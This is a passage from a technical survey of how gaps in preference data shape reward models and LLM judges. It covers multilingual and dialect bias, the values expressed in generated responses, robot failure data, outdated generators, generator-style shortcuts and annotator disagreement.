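English-only training improved the English score by 1.3 points but did not improve the other scores, while multilingual training improved all four. R3 and mR3 also differed in fine-tuning method and in the number of training examples, with 4,000 for R3 and 100,000 for mR3. The largest gain over the untrained model was under two points.

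The choice of base model mattered more. M-Prometheus-14B, an earlier judge trained on 480,000 examples in six languages, scored 79.5 per cent on M-RewardBench, nine points below Qwen3-14B without further training. The mR3 data helped an older base model, Qwen2.5-14B, far more, raising its M-RewardBench score from 77.2 to 85.4 per cent. But its English score rose almost as much, from 80.6 to 88.2 per cent, so the model had mainly learned to judge better in general.

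By 2026 the gap on this test was small. In the table above, English and the 23 languages differ by one to three points. The best judge in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had averaged 83.5 per cent over the 23 languages. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) measured 90.8 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 88.2 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The Skywork judge has a multilingual base model, but Zhang and colleagues describe its preference training as English-only. So a judge can do well on translated questions in languages that its preference pairs barely contain.

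### What a translated test measures

M-RewardBench measures whether a judge reaches the same verdict when the same content appears in another language. It does not measure whether the judge agrees with people who speak that language, because its prompts and labels come from an English test. Reviewers removed items that made sense only in English but did not add any that only a speaker of Hindi or Indonesian would write.

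Gureja and colleagues had native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish check a sample of the labels, and the speakers initially agreed with the English labels on 80 to 87 per cent of it. Most disagreements were on safety items where the annotator had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to match what the safety items were meant to test. After this and other refinements, agreement was 94 to 98 per cent. Updating the labels this way is reasonable for a test of consistency, but a test of local preferences would need to keep any real disagreement. The team also found items where the verified preference in another language was the reverse of the English one, and left cultural preferences to later work.

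Scores on other multilingual tests are often lower. A 49-billion-parameter judge that NVIDIA trained on 13 languages scored 89.0 per cent on M-RewardBench but 76.3 per cent on MM-Eval, which is not a parallel translation of one English test. MM-Eval's questions may be harder, which could explain some or all of the difference.

Pairwise accuracy can also hide errors in the scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges identical content in 23 languages, and every judge's average score varied with the language. Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the four reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. One of them, a Skywork model built on Llama, picked the better response in 93 per cent of English safety pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian ones. But with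 a single cutoff for every response, 23 per cent of the English responses passed and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. A safety filter that used a single cutoff would let through text in Ukrainian that it blocks in English.

The usual training loss doesn't prevent this, because it leaves score differences between prompts undetermined, so adding more ordinary Ukrainian pairs would not help. The loss can't be the whole cause, though. The other four judges were language models that rated each response against a written rubric, and their averages still varied by about half a point on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues found that scores were higher where the base model predicted the text less accurately, but that language still affected scores after they accounted for this.

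### Dialects

Changing the dialect of a question alters its grammar and spelling but can leave its content the same. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models handle African American Language and White Mainstream English. African American Language is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, and White Mainstream English is the variety many people treat as standard. They took the 1,843 RewardBench items that don't involve programming and rewrote the prompts and both responses in African American Language, using ten grammatical rules and ten rules for spelling words as they sound.

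All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten pairs. The average drop was 4 points and the largest was 7, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 models. In one item, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored the refusal higher when the prompt had its original wording, but scored the response that supplied a number higher when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

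The rewriting rules may account for part of the drop. Speakers of African American Language had judged each grammatical rule acceptable in at least 91 per cent of cases, but in an earlier check of the spelling rules, evaluators rated the resulting text only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that models gave to matching texts in the two varieties. All 17 models scored White Mainstream English higher when the rule-based versions were used. In 2,365 pairs where people had written both versions, six models scored White Mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. This second test is further from normal use, because the texts were mostly tweets and the models scored them without any prompt. It still suggests that the consistent penalty on the first set was partly due to unnatural text.

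In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found that the direction of the bias also depends on the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the question in standard English and once in African American Language. For algorithm problems, the answer scored 0.43 points higher on average after the standard English question. It scored higher after the dialect question for logic problems (by 0.08 points) and planning problems (by 0.14 points), and the difference for mathematics was not significant. All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. A uniform penalty on the dialect can't explain these results. Neither can a penalty on particular words, because word fragments found only in the dialect texts scored higher on their own than fragments found only in the standard texts.

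The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Yang compared the scores for one answer under two prompts, and preference pairs don't determine how those scores should compare. Mire and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so a constant offset between standard and dialect questions could not have caused the 4-point drop.

Part of the bias comes from the base models. In nine that Yang tested, the average token was about 1.75 times less probable in the dialect version of a problem than in the standard one. The difference remained when the models read the text one character at a time, so the way they split words into tokens was not the main cause. But the base model does not determine the direction of the bias. One set of reward models built on Llama 8B scored standard English an average of 0.41 points higher than the dialect when the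 base was the original version, and 0.19 points lower when it was the instruction-tuned version.

Neither study trained a judge, so how much of the gap comes from missing preference data is unknown. Measuring this would require training two judges from the same base model, one with dialect pairs and one without, much as Jin and colleagues did with text and images.

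## Gaps that come from the candidate responses

A judge model learns from a prompt only through the differences between the responses to it. Community Alignment (Zhang et al.) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response is secular, annotators can still choose the warmer or shorter one, but their labels can't show that someone wanted a religious one.

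### Values that generators rarely express

Zhang and colleagues measured this gap by comparing what people choose with what language models write. They used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

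The team prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and three responses to each: two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. About 70 per cent of the prompts used the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose between the three prepared responses and a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was their average score, excluding default answers.

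21 language models then wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o scored each answer by comparing it with the balanced response. GPT-4o had picked the right end of the dimension for 80 to 91 per cent of the prepared responses. In all five countries, people's positions centred on the balanced value and spread into all four quadrants. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned towards traditional and survival values.

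For English, Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers matched 41 per cent of human preference scores. They took the lowest score any model reached on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at or above both. This method favours the models, because it includes people whose positions are more extreme than any model's.

Some of the spread among people is due to chance, since each person's position on a dimension is based on only about seven choices. But chance does not explain why the models all fall on one side of the balanced answer. The comparison is also weaker because people chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote their own. People who wrote their own travel advice might seldom mention religion either. This difference matters little for preference data, though, because annotators also choose among responses they did not write.

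Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt. On average across the models, a set of four independent responses from one model included one expressing traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and one expressing survival values 30 per cent of the time. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, did not reliably make these values appear more often, since more random wording can still express the same values.

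Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to fill this gap. If every answer has the same probability p of being traditional, a set of four includes at least one traditional answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. At 15 per cent coverage, p is about 4 per cent, and a developer would need 23 independent answers per prompt to reach 60 per cent. The number is higher if traditional answers are concentrated on a few prompts.

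Negatively correlated sampling makes each type of answer less likely to appear again in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this by prompting one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four in one go, so the later answers can depend on the earlier ones. None of the four values appeared in the prompt, yet coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values.

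### What the extra contrast taught

To test whether this helps a model learn preferences, the team built three preference datasets from the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations. The first used responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated independently, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated with negatively-correlated sampling. GPT-4o labelled all three datasets by picking the response closer to one chosen value, so the preference to learn was the same in each.

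The team then adapted two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four alignment methods:

- prompt steering, which puts ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses
- DPO on the pairs
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o rewarded the policy by comparing its answers with responses from the dataset

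GPT-4o also judged whether the adapted model's answers were closer to the chosen value than the original model's. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses won this comparison only about half the time, even when the responses came from 21 models. With negatively correlated sampling, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Prompt steering also improved with this sampling. The gains included secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. The algebra predicts this, because a choice among four secular answers reveals as little about a preference for secular answers as about a preference for religious ones.

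These tests all evaluate tuned models, and nobody trained a separate judge on the three datasets. The DPO result is the closest to a test of a judge, since a DPO policy defines an implicit reward, but a win rate measures the policy's own answers, not how well it ranks other models' answers. The argument that these results extend to judges therefore relies mainly on the shared training data. A reward model trained on the same pairs learns from the same few contrasts in values, so the labels do little to determine how it scores a religious answer.

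Negatively correlated sampling only partly closes the gap. Four in ten sets still had no traditional answer, and the range of values depends on what the generator treats as diverse. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that contrasts in PRISM may become rarer as a conversation goes on, because the model chosen in the opening turn writes all the later candidates.

### How similar the models' answers are

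Researchers disagree about how uniform independently sampled answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models repeat both themselves and each other. In its best-known example, 25 models each responded 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time", and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent, and there were many rarer images. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. Two answers drawn at random from the newer set would both mention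 the river about 65 per cent of the time, but a developer could find the alternatives by looking for them.

The original study also counted two answers as nearly identical in meaning if their embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, had a similarity above 0.8. About 61 per cent of its pairs passed that threshold under one sampling method. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also passed, because both answered the same prompt. The convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared. Without a matched set of human answers, nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more.

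Different prompts changed the answers' wording more clearly than their ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor that most models would not produce, or told the model to write as a startling poet, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues checked which values the answers expressed instead of relying on embeddings, so their gains are less likely to reflect changes in wording alone.

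### Missing failures

A dataset may also contain too few bad responses. Bad chat answers are easy to produce, but a failed robot task takes time and can damage equipment, and teams that train robots by imitation usually discard the failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this shortage of failures leads robot reward models to give scores that are too high.

Such a reward model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and outputs a reward for each moment. The researchers tested three of these models: ReWind, Dopamine and GVL. ReWind learns mainly from successful demonstrations. Its target reward for frame t of a T-frame video is t/T, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5 and the last frame 1. ReWind also trains on artificial failures, made by shuffling or altering successful videos, with a target of 0. This teaches it to distinguish orderly progress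 from disorder, but gives it no example of a robot that carries a cup smoothly to a plate and then spills the contents. Dopamine is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically constructed progress labels. GVL prompts a vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to reason about the video and assign rewards.

The test used RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over an attempt and checked whether the totals ranked pairs of attempts as the human scores did. The three models' rankings matched the human rankings on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs when the task was picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell as the tasks became more delicate, and was 52 to 62 per cent on tool use, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

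Two videos show the problem. In one, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate. The rewards from GVL and ReWind kept rising through the spill.

GVL then received examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 per cent, but only when the examples also showed how the reward should change from moment to moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit on new tasks may be smaller.

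This supports the claim that failure data helps but does not show that missing failure data caused all the errors, because nobody trained one reward model with real failures and an otherwise identical one without them. GVL has no robot-specific reward training, so gaps in robot datasets cannot be the whole reason for its mistakes. Tian and colleagues respond that web data includes plenty of accidents but few examples of which robot behaviours people would penalise. Another objection is that video leaves out touch and force, but they answer that human evaluators can spot these failures without such signals.

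### Ageing generators

Chat datasets contain many failures, but only those of the models that wrote the responses. Newer models make different, often subtler mistakes. Singh and colleagues tested whether a judge trained on older models' responses can evaluate responses from newer models. They varied either the questions or the responses and held the other fixed.

The researchers used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Each generator answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the generators fell into two groups, which the researchers called weak and strong. The weak generators were older or smaller models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and were right 17 to 26 per cent of the time. The strong generators were newer or larger models, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, and were right 42 to 50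 per cent of the time.

Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator, so the judge could not use style differences between generators. The weak and strong datasets covered the same questions, and no judge trained on responses from its own base model. The team trained generative judges from three base models using imitation, DPO or both, with GPT-4o as the teacher. The scores are consistent accuracy, which requires the judge to be correct in both response orders, so independent guesses would score 25 per cent.

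Let A(weak, strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones. The main measures are then:

future-proofing = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

refresh advantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)

backward compatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)

compatibility shift = A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong)

The table gives the DPO results for mathematics questions that were not in the training data. The last column is for a judge that trained first on weak responses and then, more briefly, on strong ones.

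| Base model | Responses in the test | No judge training | Trained on weak | Trained on strong | Weak, then strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 30.8% | 39.4% | 39.6% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 27.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 33.8% | 56.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 29.1% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 66.8% |
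| Mistral-24B | Strong | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, future-proofing is 33.9 − 39.4 = −5.5 points, and the refresh advantage is 40.9 − 33.9 = 7.0 points. Backward compatibility is 0.2 points, so this judge could switch to strong training data without getting worse at evaluating weak responses.

Future-proofing was negative for all nine combinations of base model and training method, averaging −3.6 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with newer models' responses. But base models without judge training also scored 3.5 points lower on strong responses, so the drop may be mostly because strong responses are harder to judge.

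The refresh advantage is better evidence of a gap in the training data, because it compares two judges on the same test. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. With imitation alone, the gain was about one point. The raw scores show the largest gain, 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B trained with imitation and DPO together, although the paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B. On MMLU-Pro the gains were smaller, between 1.3 and 4.4 points.

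When evaluating weak responses, judges trained on strong responses scored only 1.1 points lower on average than judges trained on weak ones. The compatibility shift is further evidence that the match between training and test responses matters. Judges trained on strong responses did worse on weak responses than on strong ones in eight of the nine cases, even though the weak responses were easier for untrained models.

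Continual training was less effective than retraining from scratch. On strong responses, it gave Llama-3.1-8B about half the gain that retraining did, Mistral-24B about a sixth, and Ministral-8B none. Singh and colleagues write that continual training nearly matched retraining for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but their raw scores don't support this.

New questions caused a drop of similar size. On the mathematics data, trained judges scored an average of 4.9 points lower on unseen questions than on training questions from the same source paired with fresh responses, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. Difficulty explains little of this, because untrained models scored only 0.3 points lower on the unseen questions. A plausible explanation is that the judges had partly memorised the correct answers. Each problem has a single correct answer, so a judge that remembers it can pick the right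 response without checking the reasoning.

A generator's ability also affects which questions can appear in the data. If all 20 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, the generator provides no pair for it. Llama-3.3-70B provided pairs for only 34 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions. As generators improve, the easy questions drop out, and the dataset no longer includes wrong answers to them for the judge to learn from. All of these generators are now well behind the leading models, so the size of the gap for current judges is unknown.

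### When more generators make the data worse

Using more models to generate responses can add contrasts to a preference dataset, but it can also give the judge a shortcut. If one model writes most of the preferred responses, the judge can fit the labels by recognising that model's writing.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied who wrote the responses to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They used DPO to train six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how harmful the answers were, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got the worst rating. The table averages the results over the six models.

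| Preferred response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Rejected by people in the original dataset | 26% |
| Best from a pool of six models | Worst from the same pool | 28% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 55% |
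| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Model's own | 57% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses in the first, second and fourth rows. The worst results came from datasets in which the preferred and rejected responses always had different sources. The number of generators does not explain the pattern, since the pool of 11 did better than the pool of six. On general benchmarks, all of these pairing methods gave nearly the same scores when the training prompts were general-purpose, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

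When GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. Updates shrink as the model becomes confident of the label. Once recognising GPT-4o's style produces a reward gap of 5 points, updates are about 1 per cent as large as at even odds, so the model then learns very little from the differences in safety within the same pairs.

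It is not clear which features the models used. Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths of the responses, removed formatting marks and filtered for equal relevance, but none of these clearly lowered the attack rate. With only 100 test requests, they could have missed a modest improvement. Another possible cause is that DPO works less well when the preferred responses are very different from what the policy would write. A separate reward model would not have that problem.

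Evidence from reward models points to a weaker effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each response was of a particular language model by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under nine others. Across 4,800 responses, the absolute correlation between this measure and the scores from five reward models averaged about 0.1, though each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Some of this could be justified, since a better model's typical responses may deserve higher scores. Fein and colleagues could not remove the effect with a simple linear correction, and they note that style is entangled with content.

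Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or from a model in the same family, slightly higher than other reward models do. The preference data also seems to matter, because reward models trained on the Tulu preference data favoured responses from Tulu models more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

A developer can use many generators without letting a generator's identity predict the label. One way is to take both responses in each pair from the same generator and change generators between pairs, as Singh and colleagues did. The labels then don't teach the judge to favour any generator, but they also don't correct a preference it inherits from its base model. Correcting that preference requires pairs from different generators in which the one that usually wins sometimes loses because its answer is worse. Such pairs are hard to collect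 when one generator is much better than the other.

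## Gaps that come from the labels: who judged, by what standard and in what format

A preference pair with one religious and one secular reply to a grieving user contains the contrast needed to train a judge model. But the label still depends on who reads the pair, what instructions they are given and which verdicts the form lets them choose, however varied the prompts and responses in the dataset are.

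### Who judged

The 115 crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF made about 1,470 comparisons each, but more labels from them would not supply the judgments of people missing from the group. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites earlier work showing that preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people.

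Adding a few annotators from a missing group barely changes a judge trained on pooled labels. Suppose 70 per cent of the original annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 90 per cent of the new group prefer B. If the new group supplies 5 per cent of the labels, the share for A falls from 70 to 67 per cent, and the judge still ranks A first for everyone. Taking a majority vote on each pair would usually remove the new group's preference from the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work showing that models trained on majority labels inherit a bias against the views of minority annotators.

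Annotators' instructions also differ between datasets. Annotators for HelpSteer2, a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, while those for HH-RLHF had separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness. Partly for this reason, reward models trained on one preference dataset can do worse on others. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) found this with five datasets in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*.

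An AI annotator can label far more pairs than a person can, but all of its labels reflect one set of preferences, some of which have nothing to do with content. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models compare 500 pairs of responses in both orders, with verdicts from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Averaging the two verdicts isolates the effect of position, because a preference for one response's content changes sign when the responses swap places and cancels out. The average was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen models, which favoured the second response, and +0.89 for NVIDIA's Nemotron, which favoured the first. When both responses were the same text, Nemotron declared a tie only 42 per cent of the time.

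Showing each pair in both orders cancels a position bias, but a bias towards certain content is harder to remove. Developers can at least check how much the labels depend on the annotator. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a dataset that GPT-OSS-120B labelled and three other models relabelled. Only 1.2 per cent of the preference pairs reversed direction. Agreement was 94 per cent on correctness and 84 per cent on faithfulness, against 75 per cent expected by chance for each, so the faithfulness labels depended much more on which model assigned them. The four models may also share a bias that people don't have, and agreement among the models can't reveal this.

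Another safeguard is to check an AI annotator against existing labels. To train their RISE judges, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write verdicts with reasoning (*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*). They used a verdict for supervised training only if GPT-4o picked the response labelled as preferred in the source dataset, whichever response was shown first. They also balanced the data so that the preferred response was the longer one half the time. The judge could still learn GPT-4o's way of reasoning, but not verdicts that contradicted the source labels. Some of those labels, including the ones in UltraFeedback, also came from AI annotators.

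### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose half the annotators strongly prefer answer A, with a reward gap of 3 points, and the other half prefer B just as strongly. Each group chooses its favourite 95 per cent of the time, so A receives half the labels. It would also receive half if every annotator were indifferent. In both cases, a judge that pools the labels fits them best by predicting a gap of zero, and its loss is the same.

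| Annotators | Share choosing A, group 1 | Share choosing A, group 2 | Pooled share for A | Loss with one shared judge | Loss with a judge per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with opposite strong views | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Everyone indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports smaller score gaps in reward models trained on the share of annotators who chose each response than in those trained on majority labels. A small gap could therefore mean either that the audience is divided or that the two answers are similar in quality. If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can distinguish these cases by fitting one judge per group, which lowers the loss when the audience is divided but not when the answers are similar in quality.

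Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common such splits are. They obtained the individual labels for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs where all the preferences were slight. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so judges trained on it had no examples of them from that dataset.

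The team then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely reasons for the disagreement, often several per pair. Length was a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20 and 32 per cent, an ambiguous prompt in 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in a response in 14 and 24 per cent. Most of the disagreement was therefore about taste or interpretation, and treating it as random noise discards information about what people want.

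If reward models detected disagreement between annotators, their score gaps should be smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's did not make the models better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. It made them less confident in general, lowering the average predicted probability on agreed MultiPref pairs from 0.79 to 0.67.

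A prompted language model was no better at detecting disagreement. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 74 per cent of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. Where annotators disagreed about whether a request should have been refused, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. It will therefore give a lower score to a model that refuses whenever some users would want it to, even though people are divided on that policy.

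In *Artificial Hivemind*, for each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 responses and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of responses. The scores of reward models and prompted judges correlated less well with the average human rating on items the annotators disagreed on. Schaeffer and colleagues' critique of the paper concerned how similar the models' answers are and did not examine these results.

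Part of this drop in correlation is statistical. When people disagree about a pair, their average rating tends to be close to a tie, so the averages vary less across such pairs. This smaller variation lowers the correlation even if the judge is no worse.

### Personal judges, distributional judges and a common standard

Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences, because the "average user" described by pooled labels may match nobody. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and caution is poorly served on all three. A personal judge could serve that user better without serving anyone else worse. Gârbacea also cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but concedes that these conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF.

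Averaging can favour a compromise or rank it below each group's favourite. In the example above, suppose each group gives its favourite answer 3 points and the other group's favourite 0. A compromise worth 2 points to everyone wins 57 per cent of pooled comparisons against either favourite, so the shared judge ranks it first, which seems reasonable. A compromise worth 1 point wins only 43 per cent and comes last. The two favourites are then tied, and a policy trained on the shared judge may learn to produce either one, which would serve half its users poorly.

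A personalised judge needs data about each person, but PRISM has only about 18 comparisons per participant and Community Alignment about 65, far too few to train a separate reward model for each person. In practice, the judge has to share most of its parameters across users and learn only a few for each, so it still has the gaps that come from the shared prompts and responses.

The case for a common standard is strongest where more than preference is at stake. The name of South Africa's president is the same for every reader. When a user wants instructions that could hurt someone else, the claim that personalisation leaves nobody worse off fails. A developer comparing two models also needs to judge both by the same standard. Personalisation also carries risks, including filter bubbles and manipulation. Gârbacea accepts these objections in part and proposes "bounded personalization", in which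 individual tastes count within safety rules that apply to everyone.

A distributional judge predicts how much people will disagree about a response, but not who will take which side. In one version by Zhang and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a mean and a variance. The difference between two rewards then has a bell-shaped distribution, and the area under each part of the curve is the predicted share of annotators who will call the pair a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. Trained on all the individual labels, this model was as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref (66 per cent for both) and raised the AUROC for detecting contested pairs from 0.46 to 0.62. The improvement is modest, and the model would still miss many contested pairs.

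A single bell curve can't represent ratings that cluster at separate points. If half the readers rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, the best-fitting curve peaks at 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human ratings often cluster this way. Its model can output distributions with several peaks, and did so more often when human ratings were more divided. A developer can use such a judge to find contested pairs and then drop them from an evaluation or ask the user a question, but someone still has to decide whose preference the policy should follow.

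### Errors that annotators miss

Labels also mislead a judge when annotators agree for the wrong reason. Suppose one answer is right but hedged, and the other is a confident falsehood. Annotators who spot the error choose the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and those who miss it do so 30 per cent of the time. If a fifth of them spot it, the right answer's share of the labels is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43

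The judge then learns to score the falsehood about 0.28 points higher. With these numbers, the falsehood scores higher whenever fewer than 31 per cent of annotators notice it, and more labels only make the judge more confident in that ranking. A majority vote among five annotators makes the labels worse, because the right answer wins only 37 per cent of such votes.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of a response's correctness almost perfectly matched their ratings of its overall quality. Annotators evidently care about correctness, but they can reward only what they believe to be correct. Errors are involved in 14 to 24 per cent of contested pairs, but this share doesn't measure how often annotators are wrong, because if they all miss the same error, the pair looks like one they agree on and never enters the sample.

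Trained judges are, as expected, weak at recognising correct answers. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges that other teams had fine-tuned from open models. In one test, LLMBar, the judges had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one that was more fluent or detailed. They chose the correct answer in only 17 to 47 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the subset, while GPT-4 did so in 64 to 77 per cent. Two of the judges could also label single answers as factual or invented, and they were right 45 to 63 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 85 per cent for GPT-4.

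These results fit the idea that judges learn to reward errors that annotators missed, but do not prove it. Huang and colleagues did not count how many errors in polished responses the training labels had rewarded, and the base models may have already favoured fluent text. To test the idea directly, researchers could plant known errors in responses, record which ones annotators noticed, and compare judges trained on the original labels with judges trained on corrected ones. Reference answers may help annotators, as reference material helped the judges in LongJudgeBench.

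### What the form of the verdict leaves out

A label can record only the distinctions that the annotation format allows. If an annotator can only accept or reject each response, and accepts two out of three, the labels don't show which of those two is better. A pair made from them has no preferred response, so a judge model can't learn from the contrast between them.

Gondara and colleagues measured this loss with AI annotators scoring 15,406 UltraFeedback responses, about four per prompt. With an accept-or-reject verdict, two or more responses tied for the top score on 77 to 78 per cent of prompts. The share was 60 to 66 per cent on a 1–5 scale and 40 to 47 per cent on a 0–100 scale. The 0–100 scale reduced ties less than its 101 values suggest, because the models mostly used multiples of five. Two responses tied as often as they would on a scale with seven to ten equally used levels.

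The lost detail may not always matter. The team used one model's scores to select training data and fine-tuned 66 chat models, including baselines. Models trained on selected data generally beat those trained on a random sample. No scoring format was reliably better than another, though differences in win rate below about three to five percentage points could have gone undetected. Nobody trained a judge on these labels, so the effect on judges is unknown.

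### Judges trained on one format

A second problem arises when a judge model is trained on only one verdict format. The main early evidence again comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran the four fine-tuned judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) | Multi-turn dialogue |
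|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
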